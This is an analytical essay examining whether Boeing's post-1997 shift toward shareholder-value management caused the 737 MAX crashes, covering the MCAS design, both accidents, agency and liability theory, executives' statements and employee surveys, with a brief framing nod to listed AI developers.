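# Boeing's turn to shareholder-value management and what it suggests for safety-critical firms, including listed AI developers

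## Boeing, the two 737 MAX crashes and the claim to be tested

Boeing is an American maker of airliners, military aircraft and spacecraft. Boeing and its European rival Airbus build most of the world's large passenger jets. In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading, and flight-control software responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

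Many writers trace the crashes to how Boeing's leaders ran the company after it bought McDonnell Douglas, another American planemaker, in 1997. They argue that executives began to put financial returns ahead of engineering, and that this eventually led to the 737 MAX. If they are right, Boeing is a warning for other companies with public shareholders and products that can do great harm. These may now include frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. But the claim combines several assertions, and some are much easier to support than others.

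### The merger and the years since

By the late 1990s McDonnell Douglas, Boeing's main American competitor, was financially weak, and its strength was in military aircraft. Boeing bought it, and according to Airways Magazine only two of its airliners survived the merger, one under a Boeing name and the other purely as a freighter. Boeing's chief executive, Philip Condit, kept his post, but Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became president and chief operating officer, and another McDonnell Douglas executive became chief financial officer. *Boeing 737 MAX*, a Stanford business school case study by Larcker and Tayan, says that McDonnell Douglas had emphasized financial performance, while Boeing had emphasized engineering quality. In 2001 Condit moved the headquarters from Seattle, where Boeing designed its airliners, to Chicago.

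| Chief executive | In office | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Condit | to December 2003 | 1997: Boeing buys McDonnell Douglas. 2001: headquarters move to Chicago. |
| Harry Stonecipher | December 2003 to March 2005 | Returns from retirement to succeed Condit; resigns after breaching company ethics rules. |
| James McNerney | 2005 to July 2015 | December 2010: Airbus launches the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. August 2011: Boeing announces the 737 MAX. |
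| Dennis Muilenburg | July 2015 to December 2019 | March 2017: US regulators certify the MAX. October 2018 and March 2019: the two crashes. March 2019: regulators ground the aircraft. |
| David Calhoun | January 2020 to August 2024 | November 2020: US regulators clear the MAX to fly again. January 2024: a panel called a door plug blows out of a MAX in flight. |
| Kelly Ortberg | since August 2024 | 2026: US regulators certify two further versions of the MAX. |

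Those two versions are the 737-7 and the 737-10, whose approval Boeing (2026) announced with its third-quarter results. In the same release, Boeing reported a record order backlog of $745 billion and a loss of 26 cents a share. It has also begun early work on a possible new jet. But Ortberg wants better finances, technology and deliveries first, according to *New Boeing aircraft development hampered by backlog of existing orders, says CEO* (Compton, 2026).

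### How an airliner wins approval

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new model, a regulator must issue a type certificate, its formal finding that the design meets the safety rules. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer that alters an existing model can ask for an amended certificate instead, which is quicker. Larcker and Tayan put the time to design, build and certify an aircraft at five to nine years for a new design and three to five for a modified one. Boeing took the shorter route with the MAX by fitting new engines to the 737, which was first certified in 1967. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted the MAX as the 737's twelfth derivative in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

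The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's own employees carry out safety approvals on its behalf, an arrangement known as delegated certification. At Boeing these employees are called authorized representatives. They know the aircraft well, and relying on them saves the FAA from hiring many more engineers. But Boeing pays their salaries, so regulators worry about undue pressure, meaning pressure to favour schedule or cost over an independent safety judgement.

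The FAA also decides how much training pilots need to move from an older version of an aircraft to a new one. It grades the differences between the two from A to E. Levels A and B call for no more than written notice, classroom teaching or a course on a computer, while levels C to E require time in a simulator or in the air. Airlines care a great deal about the grade because simulator sessions are expensive, and an airline with thousands of 737 pilots would have to take every one of them off the schedule. Southwest Airlines, the first MAX customer, had a clause in its contract that cut the price of each aircraft by $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. So Boeing had a strong commercial reason to make the MAX feel like its predecessor, the 737 NG.

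### How MCAS worked

The new engines made that difficult because they were larger than the old ones and the 737 sits low. The NG's engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new engines higher and farther forward.

A wing's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a point. Beyond that point, the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing and lift falls, which is called a stall. Near a stall, the MAX's larger engine housings made it easier than before to pull the nose up further. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* describes the aircraft as perfectly flyable in this condition by a pilot who knew of the quirk. But US rules also require the control column to resist a pilot's pull, and on the MAX this resistance became too weak.

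Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The FAA (2020) explained in its review of the aircraft that MCAS was meant to give the control column the required feel in conditions that an airliner seldom meets. Larcker and Tayan, like many others, describe it more broadly as a stall-prevention system.

MCAS acted on the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged panels on the stabilizer's rear edge. They can also tilt the whole stabilizer with a switch on the control wheel. This is called trimming, and it balances the aircraft so that pilots don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. If the stabilizer tilts far enough, it will overpower the elevators.

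The MAX has a sensor on each side of its nose that measures the angle of attack, using a small vane that lines up with the airflow. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. If its reading passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to bring the nose down. The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees a second, by as much as 2.5 degrees at low speed, so a full command lasted about nine seconds. In a real approach to a stall, the angle of attack would then drop and MCAS would reverse its correction.

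With a sensor stuck on a high reading, the angle never appeared to drop. A pilot who felt the nose going down would press the trim switch to bring it back up. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, which issued a new command five seconds later because the false reading was still there. Each command added its full amount regardless of how far the stabilizer had already tilted. If a pilot at low speed reversed only one degree of each 2.5-degree command, the stabilizer would be 4.5 degrees too far nose-down after three rounds.

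Pilots could respond by using two cutout switches between the seats to disconnect the stabilizer's motor, then trimming with a hand-turned wheel. But they first had to recognise the problem while the same bad sensor was setting off several other warnings. Boeing had meant every MAX to have an alert showing that the two sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

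### The two flights

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang on 29 October 2018. Mechanics had recently fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that an earlier repair had left miscalibrated. The fault had appeared on the aircraft's previous flight, when the crew used the cutout switches and continued to their destination. Larcker and Tayan note that that flight's pilot did not fully report the trouble to the ground crew. On Flight 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, and a diver later died in the recovery effort.

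Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, they concluded that Boeing set events in motion but that the crash also required other failures. Euronews (2019) reported that the main types of cause were design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

The previous flight somewhat reassured the FAA. The agency's analysts concluded that an average crew with no forewarning could diagnose and handle the failure using existing procedures. On 7 November the agency ordered airlines to follow a revised checklist for a stabilizer that moves by itself. The order did not mention MCAS, which most pilots had never heard of. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later. Pilots got written instructions but no formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

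Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 and crashed six minutes later, killing all 157 people on board. One sensor again gave a falsely high angle, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. According to Larcker and Tayan, the pilots switched the system off as instructed but could not then trim the plane by hand because the force of the air on the tail was too great. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after satellite tracking data and wreckage indicated a link with the first crash.

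Investigators still disagree about parts of this second accident. Ethiopia's investigators concluded in their final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, that the probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS following a wrong sensor reading. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, accepted that MCAS had acted on bad data. But it held that something, most likely a bird, had torn off the sensor's vane, and that Ethiopia's investigators had left out the evidence for this. It also argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures of the time. Even on the NTSB's account, one bird strike was enough to trigger the sequence, and Boeing already knew about the first crash.

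The grounding lasted 20 months. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle rises, and it can no longer tilt the stabilizer further than the elevators can counteract. The FAA also required simulator training, as the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* notes. Boeing had promised its customers that they could avoid this training.

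### The claim in five links

Shareholder-value management means running a company mainly to raise returns to its shareholders, usually judged by share price, earnings and the cash paid out to them. A company can pay that cash as dividends or use it to buy its own shares from shareholders, which is called a buyback. Dividends and buybacks together are its payout. A buyback leaves fewer shares to divide the profit among, so it raises earnings per share. A company that earns $100 million and has 100 million shares earns $1 a share. If it buys back ten million shares, it earns $1.11 a share, even though its profit hasn't changed.

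None of this is improper, and a company with more cash than good projects probably should return some to shareholders. The worry in aerospace is that investors watch free cash flow, the cash left from operations after spending on plant and equipment, and a clean-sheet airliner reduces it for years before the first delivery. "Wall Street does not want to hear about new clean-sheet planes," the analyst Ken Herbert told Fortune.

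The financialization explanation is the claim that Boeing's shift to shareholder-value management weakened its engineering and so led to the MAX crashes. Fortune's writers and the journalist Peter Robison, who spent hundreds of hours interviewing Boeing engineers, date the shift to the 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. In From Day One's *Lessons of Boeing's Cultural Decline*, Robison ties the company's preoccupation with schedule, cost and shareholder value directly to leaders who came from McDonnell Douglas. Larcker and Tayan list the change of culture among the causes but end by asking whether the criticism is valid.

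The explanation is correct only if five claims are all true. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole explanation only about a 33% chance.

1. Management's aims changed. The evidence here is what executives said at the time and what employees reported, in interviews and in surveys. The change also has to have outlasted the people who brought it. McNerney, who was in charge when Boeing launched the MAX, came from General Electric and 3M, not from McDonnell Douglas.

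2. Money and authority moved away from engineering. Company accounts can settle much of the question about money. Authority is harder to trace, and the 787, the airliner Boeing developed before the MAX, is the most useful case because Boeing handed so much of the work to suppliers. A large payout is not enough by itself, since a rich company may be able to afford both its shareholders and its engineers.

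3. This altered design decisions. Internal emails, minutes and sworn testimony bear on this, along with economic theory about when pressure from investors should lead managers to skimp on safety. The obvious rival explanation is Airbus. In 2011 American Airlines, for years a Boeing-only customer, was about to order hundreds of A320-family jets, and almost any management would have wanted a quick answer to that.

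4. Those decisions caused the crashes. Accident investigators have done most of the work on this link, and the part MCAS played is not in serious dispute. How much weight to give the design, as against maintenance, crew actions and the FAA's oversight, is still open to argument.

5. A differently run Boeing would have avoided them. Nobody can rerun the 2010s with other executives, so the evidence has to come from comparisons: with Boeing before the merger, with Airbus, with large samples of other firms, and with railroads and a power utility under similar financial pressure. Boeing's attempt to reform itself since 2024 offers one more. This link can fail even if the other four hold, because engineers at a company with no interest in its share price might still have re-engined the 737 and trusted a single sensor.

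## What economic theory predicts about share price and safety

A fatal crash costs a planemaker's shareholders a great deal of money, so managers who work for shareholders won't necessarily build less safe aircraft. Economists have given good reasons both for expecting more risk under shareholder-value management and for expecting less.

### The case for working for shareholders

The best-known statement of the doctrine is a newspaper essay by the economist Milton Friedman. *A Friedman doctrine* (1970) argues that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In Friedman's view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the proceeds. He held that this is a job for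 elected governments.

Friedman's doctrine leaves plenty of room for safety spending. He had no objection to spending that serves a company's long-run interest, such as a large employer paying for amenities in its small town because they help it attract staff. A planemaker can similarly justify test flights because they protect future orders. Friedman's rules also forbid deception and fraud, which would cover misleading a regulator. The doctrine rules out only safety spending that neither pays for itself nor is required by law or custom. Its effect on safety therefore depends heavily on how much of the harm from an accident the firm bears and on how good the rules are.

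*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) argues that what managers do will always diverge somewhat from what owners want. This divergence has three costs: what owners spend on monitoring managers, what managers spend on proving they can be trusted, and the loss that remains despite both. The paper mostly describes how people behave, though writers often treat it as an argument for shareholder value. It calls the question of what a firm's objective should be "seriously misleading", because a firm is a web of contracts and not a person.

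Jensen (2010) later argued, in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, that firms should have one objective, which is to maximise their total market value. He held that society does best when every firm does this, provided that there are no monopolies and no externalities, meaning costs that fall on outsiders. Boeing fits neither condition well, because it has only one serious rival in large airliners and the people who die in a crash are mostly not its shareholders.

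Still, the firm bears some of the harm itself through compensation, a damaged reputation and lost orders. Lost orders are probably a weaker threat than they seem, because an airline that gives up on Boeing can do little except join the queue at Airbus. Boeing's backlog has reached a record since the crashes. Customers can complain, however. Social Europe's *Will Boeing crash 'shareholder value'?* describes how AerCap, the world's largest aircraft leasing company, wanted Boeing to put safety ahead of its financial targets. But that was after the door-plug blowout in 2024, five years after the second crash.

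### Long-run value and today's share price

Defenders of shareholder value say that Boeing's managers failed by their own standard. The textbook chapter *Is Shareholder Value Maximization the Right Objective?* quotes Jensen's 2001 statement that no firm maximises its value with poor products or unhappy customers. A 2024 commentary in Fortune likewise found no inherent conflict between shareholder value and a strong safety culture. *Boeing's Crisis*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, blames bad business decisions that did shareholders no good.

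This defence is right that a manager who ignores accidents isn't maximising a company's long-run value, because that value by definition includes the losses from any future accident. But nobody can observe long-run value, so boards and investors go by the usual financial measures instead. The financialization explanation is about the effects of relying on those measures. Someone can agree with Jensen and still think that this reliance made Boeing's aircraft less safe.

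Pearson's *Does profit maximisation lead to maximum profit?*, a post for economics students, uses Boeing to ask whether a company might earn more in the long run by focusing on design, safety and satisfied customers than by pursuing profit directly.

In an ideal market, a company's share price today would match its long-run value. If the company announced a sensible plan to modernise its factories, its shares should rise at once. As *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains, even a trader who sells the following week would then gain from the long-term investment. But this works only if investors know about the investment, as they can with a new factory. They can't see whether an engineer spent a third week on a hazard analysis.

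Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that such hidden choices cause trouble even when investors are perfectly rational. In Stein's model, investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings by quietly skipping worthwhile investments, which lowers next year's earnings by a larger amount. They care about the long run, but they also expect to sell some of their shares at today's price. They keep skipping investments until

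c′(b) = (1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πa / r)

Here c′(b) is the amount of next year's earnings that managers will sacrifice for one more dollar this year. The discount rate is r, π is the fraction of their shares that managers will sell now, and a is the weight, between 0 and 1, that investors give to this year's earnings in their forecasts. If managers sell nothing, they sacrifice no more than 1 + r, which is the right amount. With the illustrative values r = 10%, π = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the formula gives 1.83, so managers will sacrifice $1.83 next year to show an extra dollar now, when they should stop at $1.10.

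Investors know that managers inflate earnings, so they mark every company down accordingly. They also mark down a company whose manager has stopped inflating earnings, because they can't tell it apart from the others. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts sensibly and both end up worse off.

Stein's examples were customer service and pricing, but safety engineering also fits the model well, because its cost lowers this year's profit and its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen.

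The model also implies that buybacks can make managers worry more about the share price, because they use up cash that the company could have invested without selling new shares. By contrast, Jensen argued in 1986 that having little spare cash disciplines managers who would otherwise waste money. He attributed short-termism mainly to managers who own little stock and earn bonuses based on accounting profit, or who misunderstand what drives share prices.

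### Rewarding the work that is easy to measure

Employers face a similar problem inside the firm. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Critics of paying teachers by test scores, for example, fear that teachers will neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's closest example to aircraft manufacturing is a builder who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how much attention goes into the details. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, and that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee. The builder then doesn't mind how that work is divided between speed and detail, and will follow the homeowner's wishes. But with any bonus for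 speed, however small, the builder will put all of his effort into speed. So the best contract has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to financial risk.

The result is this stark because, in the model, time spent on one task takes time away from the other. When one kind of work makes another easier, a bonus can improve both. A planemaker that catches defects early saves money on rework and gets a safer aircraft, so cost targets may improve safety in that case. They seem much less likely to encourage a test that might delay certification.

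Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving hard-to-measure tasks to separate people and making those people's pay depend less on results. Boeing's authorized representatives, for example, would have no bonus tied to the schedule. Aghion and Stein (2008) apply the same reasoning to whole companies, whose managers choose between growth and profit margins partly according to which goal investors are rewarding.

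### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A planemaker can save $40 million a year by cutting back on testing and engineering review. The cut raises the chance of a major accident from 0.1% to 0.3% a year, and an accident would cost the company $30 billion.

| | Without the cut | With the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident each year | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Owners' expected accident cost each year | $30 million | $90 million |
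| Chance of an accident in six years | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The cut saves the owners $40 million a year but adds $60 million a year to their expected accident costs, so on average they lose $20 million a year. But a chief executive who makes the cut and stays for six years will have saved $240 million and has a 98% chance of leaving without an accident, so most executives who make this mistake will look like good managers.

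The share price may reward them too. Suppose investors value the company at 20 times its annual profit. If they notice only the saving, they will add $800 million to its value, but if they also understood the risk, they would subtract $400 million.

A manager doesn't have to be cynical to approve the cut. One who believed it would raise the annual risk only to 0.2% should approve it, because the expected cost to the owners would then be $30 million, less than the saving. The company won't learn from experience in time that the estimate was too low, since even at 0.3% a year it would expect one accident every 333 years.

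An accident cost of $30 billion is plausible. Chen (2025) puts Boeing's core operating losses at more than $33 billion over the six years to late 2024, although the pandemic and loss-making defence contracts account for some of that.

Suppose the accident would do $300 billion of harm, but the company can still lose only the $30 billion it has. The owners' expected loss is unchanged, so they should still refuse the cut. But the cut would now raise the total expected harm, including the owners' losses, by $600 million a year. If it saved $100 million a year instead of $40 million, the owners would gain a net $40 million a year while other people lost $540 million. The same conflict arises for any cut that saves between $60 million and $600 million a year. Managers with perfect information and endless patience would make such a cut, and tying their pay to long-term results wouldn't stop them.

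### When a firm can't pay for the harm

Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages "judgment proof." *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a person with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Such people take too little care and are too willing to start dangerous activities. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

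Jensen and Meckling had found a similar problem with debt. An entrepreneur who puts in $10,000 and borrows $100 million has a strong reason to gamble, since the lenders will bear most of any loss. Lenders expect this, so they charge more or write restrictions into the loan, but people who live near a nuclear plant have no such contract with its owners.

If a firm must pay for every accident it causes, its care will depend on its assets. If it must pay only when it was negligent, it can avoid liability by taking proper care, and Shavell found that this can be enough to make a firm careful even when its assets are worth somewhat less than the harm it could cause.

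Governments can also require liability insurance, but this works well only if insurers can tell how careful a firm is. Otherwise an insured firm may take less care, because its own money is no longer at risk. Governments can instead require a minimum level of assets, although Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that this may exclude some firms that should be in the market. They can also regulate safety directly, as they do in aviation. Direct regulation is limited by what the regulator knows, and the FAA gets much of its knowledge from Boeing's own employees.

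Shavell's problem, that firms take too little care when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause, probably explains little about the MAX crashes. Even at $15 million a life, the 346 deaths come to about $5.2 billion. The crashes cost Boeing more than that even if they caused only a sixth of the losses Chen reports. Boeing therefore had enough to lose to be careful, so hidden cuts and badly designed rewards are more likely explanations.

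### Predictions that separate the theories

A company that cuts costs, reports wider profit margins and later has an accident fits almost all of these theories. Stein made a similar point about companies bought out with borrowed money, which tend to reduce both costs and investment afterwards. Economists who trust market pressure think these cuts remove waste, but the cuts may also remove some good projects. It is more useful to know what managers cut, when they cut it and how the company paid them.

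If shareholder pressure protects long-run value, safety work should survive cost cutting, because it pays for itself. Executives with large shareholdings should also run safer companies than executives whose bonuses depend on accounting profit.

Stein's model implies that managers will cut where outsiders can't see, for instance in test hours or experienced staff. They should cut plant and equipment least because that spending appears in the accounts, so healthy capital spending at Boeing wouldn't rule out cuts elsewhere. The cuts should be deepest when executives are about to sell shares or the company is short of cash. Mature companies should also be more prone to such cuts than start-ups, because a start-up's current earnings are a poor guide to its future.

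In Stein's model, the threat of a takeover should make the problem worse, whereas Jensen expected it to discipline managers. Boeing and Airbus offer a limited test. HeraldNet's *Why didn't shareholders rein in Boeing mismanagement?* calls Boeing an unattractive target and notes that France, Germany and Spain together hold enough of Airbus to block a bid. If Jensen was right, Airbus's managers should be more complacent than Boeing's.

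If the main problem is the one Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, the bonus formula should matter more than who owns the company. A state-owned planemaker that rewarded managers for meeting deadlines would neglect safety too. Safety figures that are easy to count, such as workplace injuries, might improve while rare design hazards grew worse.

In Shavell's account, a firm's risk-taking depends on the size of the worst possible accident relative to its assets, so a family company with patient owners would take the same risks as a listed one. Internal documents could also help show which explanation applies. If managers estimated the full harm from an accident and went ahead because the company could never be made to pay for it, that would point to the problem Shavell describes. If they discussed cost and schedule at length and hardly mentioned accidents, badly designed rewards would be the more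 likely explanation.

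## Executives' statements and employee surveys on how Boeing changed after 1997

In February 2004 Harry Stonecipher, who had just become Boeing's chief executive, told the Chicago Tribune, "When people say I changed the culture of Boeing ..." He wanted managers to run Boeing like a business rather than "a great engineering firm". He added that it was a great engineering firm, but that people invest in a company to make money. Both the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and Larcker and Tayan quote the remark in explaining how the merger changed Boeing. It is unusually direct evidence for the first link in the financialization explanation, that management's aims changed.

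Stonecipher had been making the same point since the merger. Greenberg, Grunberg and two colleagues followed Boeing's workforce for ten years. *Rough Landings* (2010), an excerpt from their book *Turbulence*, describes speeches and interviews from 1997 and 1998 in which Stonecipher promised that Boeing would stop selling aircraft at no profit and would aim for margins of at least 10%. According to the excerpt, he also told employees to stop behaving like a family and become a team, and said that anyone who didn't perform would lose their place on it.

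### Hindsight

The best-known histories of Boeing's decline came out after the crashes. Jerry Useem and Maureen Tkacik published long magazine articles in 2019, and Peter Robison's book *Flying Blind* followed in 2021. David Gelles's *The Man Who Broke Capitalism* (2022) treats Boeing as one of several companies harmed by General Electric's management style. All four writers knew the outcome when they chose their witnesses and scenes. Shorter commentary was also written in hindsight. *Boeing's Decline Traced to Decades of Catering to Shareholders Above All Others* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the industry analyst Richard Aboulafia's summary of Boeing's philosophy: "Crush the workers. Share price. Share price. Share price." The paper also overstates the number of deaths in the two crashes as more than 500.

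Accounts from before the crashes describe much the same change. The Seattle Times' *New bottom line is retirement* (2002), written when Stonecipher first retired, describes how he collected daily cash-flow reports and urged colleagues at an "engineering-dominated" company to pay more attention to financial data. One investor, whose firm owned two million Boeing shares, was sorry to see him go and said Boeing was full of brilliant engineers who sometimes gave the impression that they didn't care about the shareholder.

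In 2002 an investor praised the attention to shareholders that Aboulafia condemned in 2024. With hindsight, people have changed their judgment of what Stonecipher did, but they don't seem to have made up the facts.

The extent of the change is less certain. Executives tend to exaggerate their own influence, and Stonecipher had a reason to sound tough in 2004 because Boeing had just been through scandals over defence contracts. In *Stonecipher's style helps Boeing*, Carpenter (2004) credited the new chief executive with restoring order while the share price rose 30%. Under Stonecipher, Boeing also launched the 787, an entirely new airliner. A manager who cared only about the next quarter's earnings would hardly have done that, although Boeing pushed a large part of the cost onto its suppliers.

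### What was wrong with the old Boeing

Stonecipher's complaint about the old company had some basis. Boeing had taken more orders than its factories could handle. In 1997 it was trying to roughly double its output of airliners, and it ran short of parts and experienced workers. That October it stopped the 737 and 747 assembly lines for about a month, and it finished the year with its first annual loss in half a century. The merger had closed only in August, so these problems came from the old Boeing, which was run by engineers.

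Greenberg and colleagues sharply criticize what came next, but they also call the old Boeing a "somewhat bloated, plodding firm" that had to change quickly to compete. Airlines had become much more careful about costs after the US government deregulated fares and routes, and Airbus was gaining customers.

The changes did make Boeing more efficient. According to Northwest Labor Press' *Why workers fell out of love with Boeing* (2011), which draws on interviews with two of the book's authors, assembling a 737 took 22 days with three shifts a day in 1999 (66 shifts) and 11 days with two shifts a day in 2005 (22 shifts). Boeing learned some of its new methods from Toyota and sent more than 1,500 executives, managers and other employees to Japan to study them.

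Those trips began in 1993, four years before the merger. Boeing's own leaders had started to cut costs before anyone arrived from McDonnell Douglas, so a cheaper production line is poor evidence that the newcomers had changed the company's aims. The sociologist Leon Grunberg, a co-author, blamed the fall in morale that the surveys found on a "careless, cavalier attitude to layoffs", not on the Toyota methods.

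### Managers from General Electric

Stonecipher, James McNerney and David Calhoun all spent much of their careers at General Electric (GE), an American industrial group, and held senior jobs in its jet engine business. They knew aviation, but they had also learned to manage at a company famous for its financial discipline. Under Jack Welch, who led it from 1981 to 2001, GE set demanding financial targets for each of its businesses and pushed out the managers it ranked in the bottom tenth each year.

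Boeing's new managers set targets for profit margins and favoured return on net assets, which is profit divided by the value of the assets a business ties up. Suppose a division earns $100 million a year from factories and equipment worth $1 billion, a return of 10%. If it sells half of them to a supplier and then buys the parts it used to make there for more than they cost to make, its profit might fall to $80 million. But its return would rise to 16%, because it now has only $500 million of assets. A manager whose bonus depends on this measure therefore gains by handing work to suppliers, even when the company earns less. Later, under McNerney, Boeing also pressed its suppliers for price cuts through a programme called Partnering for Success.

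It is less clear whether Boeing copied GE's ranking of managers. Stonecipher's warning in a speech about staying on the team is similar in spirit, but that threat doesn't show that Boeing dismissed a fixed share of its managers every year.

The GE connection also fits the sequence of events rather poorly. Philip Condit, who agreed to the merger, was a career Boeing engineer, as was Dennis Muilenburg, who was in charge when regulators certified the MAX and when both aircraft crashed. McNerney ran the company when it launched the MAX and during most of the design work. Anyone who blames GE's methods has to argue that by 2015 they were so established at Boeing that even a lifelong Boeing engineer would follow them. That may be right, and it is what people usually mean by "culture". But any chief executive with thousands of MAX orders to fill, and Airbus ahead, might have behaved much the same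 way.

### The moves to Chicago and Arlington

When Condit moved Boeing's headquarters to Chicago, he argued that a headquarters close to one of the main businesses inevitably gets drawn into running it day to day. An executive who led the move, quoted by Larcker and Tayan, said that the headquarters "needed to be in a neutral location". This aim was reasonable, because after the merger Boeing had large defence and space businesses elsewhere in the country, and their managers might well have suspected that a head office in Seattle would favour airliners.

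Critics object that Condit got the separation he wanted. For the first time, Boeing's most senior executives no longer worked near the engineers who designed its airliners, and Larcker and Tayan conclude that the executives communicated less with the leaders of the commercial aircraft division.

The headquarters move to Chicago is relevant to the second link, that money and authority moved away from engineering, but it doesn't show that anyone in Chicago overruled an engineer. The commercial division kept its own chief executive and its engineering managers in the Seattle area, and the people who designed and approved MCAS worked there. If the move contributed to the crashes, it probably did so indirectly. Executives 1,700 miles away may have been slower to hear bad news, or set deadlines without knowing how hard they were to meet.

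In 2022 Boeing announced that it would move its headquarters again, from Chicago to Arlington, Virginia, close to the Pentagon. It said the move would bring it nearer to customers and give it access to engineering talent. The move came too late to have contributed to the crashes. At most it suggests that, three years after them, Boeing's leaders still didn't think they needed to be near the people who design its airliners.

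### What employees told researchers

In February 2000, long before the MAX, Boeing's engineers and technical staff, most of them around Seattle, went on strike for 40 days. They wanted better pay and benefits, but many also complained that the new management didn't respect them. A person could join for either reason, so the strike is only a rough measure of how they felt about management.

For the research behind *Turbulence*, a team sent questionnaires in 1996 to about 5,000 people chosen at random from more than 80,000 Boeing workers in the Seattle area. *When the Retrenched Are Better Off* (Conlin, 2009) reports that about 3,500 took part, which implies a response rate of around 70%. The team repeated the survey three times over the next ten years and added about 60 interviews and 20 focus groups.

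The first survey came before the merger, so it provides a rough baseline. In *Rough Landings*, Greenberg and colleagues report that satisfaction and commitment then fell sharply and stress rose. They link this to the merger, repeated layoffs, cultural change and a focus on short-term profit. They report that morale recovered after Boeing started the 787 programme in 2003. One engineer at the time described the new aircraft as proof that the company still had the faith to invest.

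In an earlier paper, *The Changing Workplace and Its Effects* (Grunberg, Moore and colleagues, 2008), the same researchers measured how complete this recovery was among 525 workers who had answered all four surveys at a large company. The paper's summary doesn't name the company, but the researchers, the ten-year period and the number of workers all match the Boeing study. By the fourth survey, shortly after business had picked up, most of the workers' attitudes to their jobs and employer had returned to their initial levels, but some effects on health and home life remained.

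Employees' attitudes fell and rose with the company's fortunes, which is hard to reconcile with the financialization explanation. If the merger had permanently turned Boeing into a company its employees no longer believed in, their attitudes should have stayed low. The worst years for jobs also had an obvious cause outside the company, and almost any planemaker would have cut jobs then. Washington Alliance for Competitive Economy's *What If Boeing Left Washington* (2009) records that Boeing cut 27,000 jobs in the state, a third of its workforce there, between September 2001 and June 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 sharply reduced demand for new airliners.

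Grunberg would reply that the nature of the layoffs had changed. He told the Northwest Labor Press that Boeing had always dismissed people when orders dried up, but that workers now saw layoffs as part of the business strategy. That is probably how workers felt, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why Boeing made the cuts after 2001.

There are also two reasons to be cautious about the recovery. The 525 workers were only 15% of the original 3,500, and the unhappiest may have left in the meantime. A return to the attitudes of 1996 could also mean a return to a fairly low level, because Boeing had cut tens of thousands of jobs in the early 1990s and its machinists had ended a 69-day strike only weeks before 1996 began.

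The people who left seem to have been better off. Conlin reports that average depression scores were nearly twice as high among those who stayed as among those who left. The researchers also found that those who left were less likely to drink heavily. Sarah Moore, a psychologist on the team, said the comparison accounted for differences in age and earlier health, but it was still hard to prove that Boeing caused the difference. These findings don't measure safety, though exhausted and anxious people presumably make more mistakes.

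Most of what the surveys measured is only loosely connected with safety. *Professors ask Boeing staff* (Gross, 2013) describes a further survey, sent to more than 30,000 Boeing workers in 2013, which asked how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I live, eat, and breathe my job". An engineer can agree with that while working for a manager who ignores hazards, or be thoroughly fed up and still get a dangerous part redesigned.

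The interviews bear more directly on the question. Greenberg and colleagues describe a culture of "fear, distrust and silence", and say it silenced employees who had warned early that Boeing was giving away too much of the work on the 787. If so, engineers had lost some of their influence several years before work on the MAX began. But they published this in 2010, when the 787 was already years late and employees had reason to remember having doubts.

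Grunberg and Moore interviewed three dozen current and retired workers for a second book. *New Book Explores Changing Attitudes Among Boeing Workers About The Company* (Gross, 2015) reports that people who had known the old Boeing were wistful about it and bitter about the company's leaders. One described the executives from McDonnell Douglas as mainly finance people who had cut through Boeing's own managers like a knife through butter. Employees who joined after the merger almost always rated the culture more highly. One of them said the company's main goal was profit and saw nothing wrong with that.

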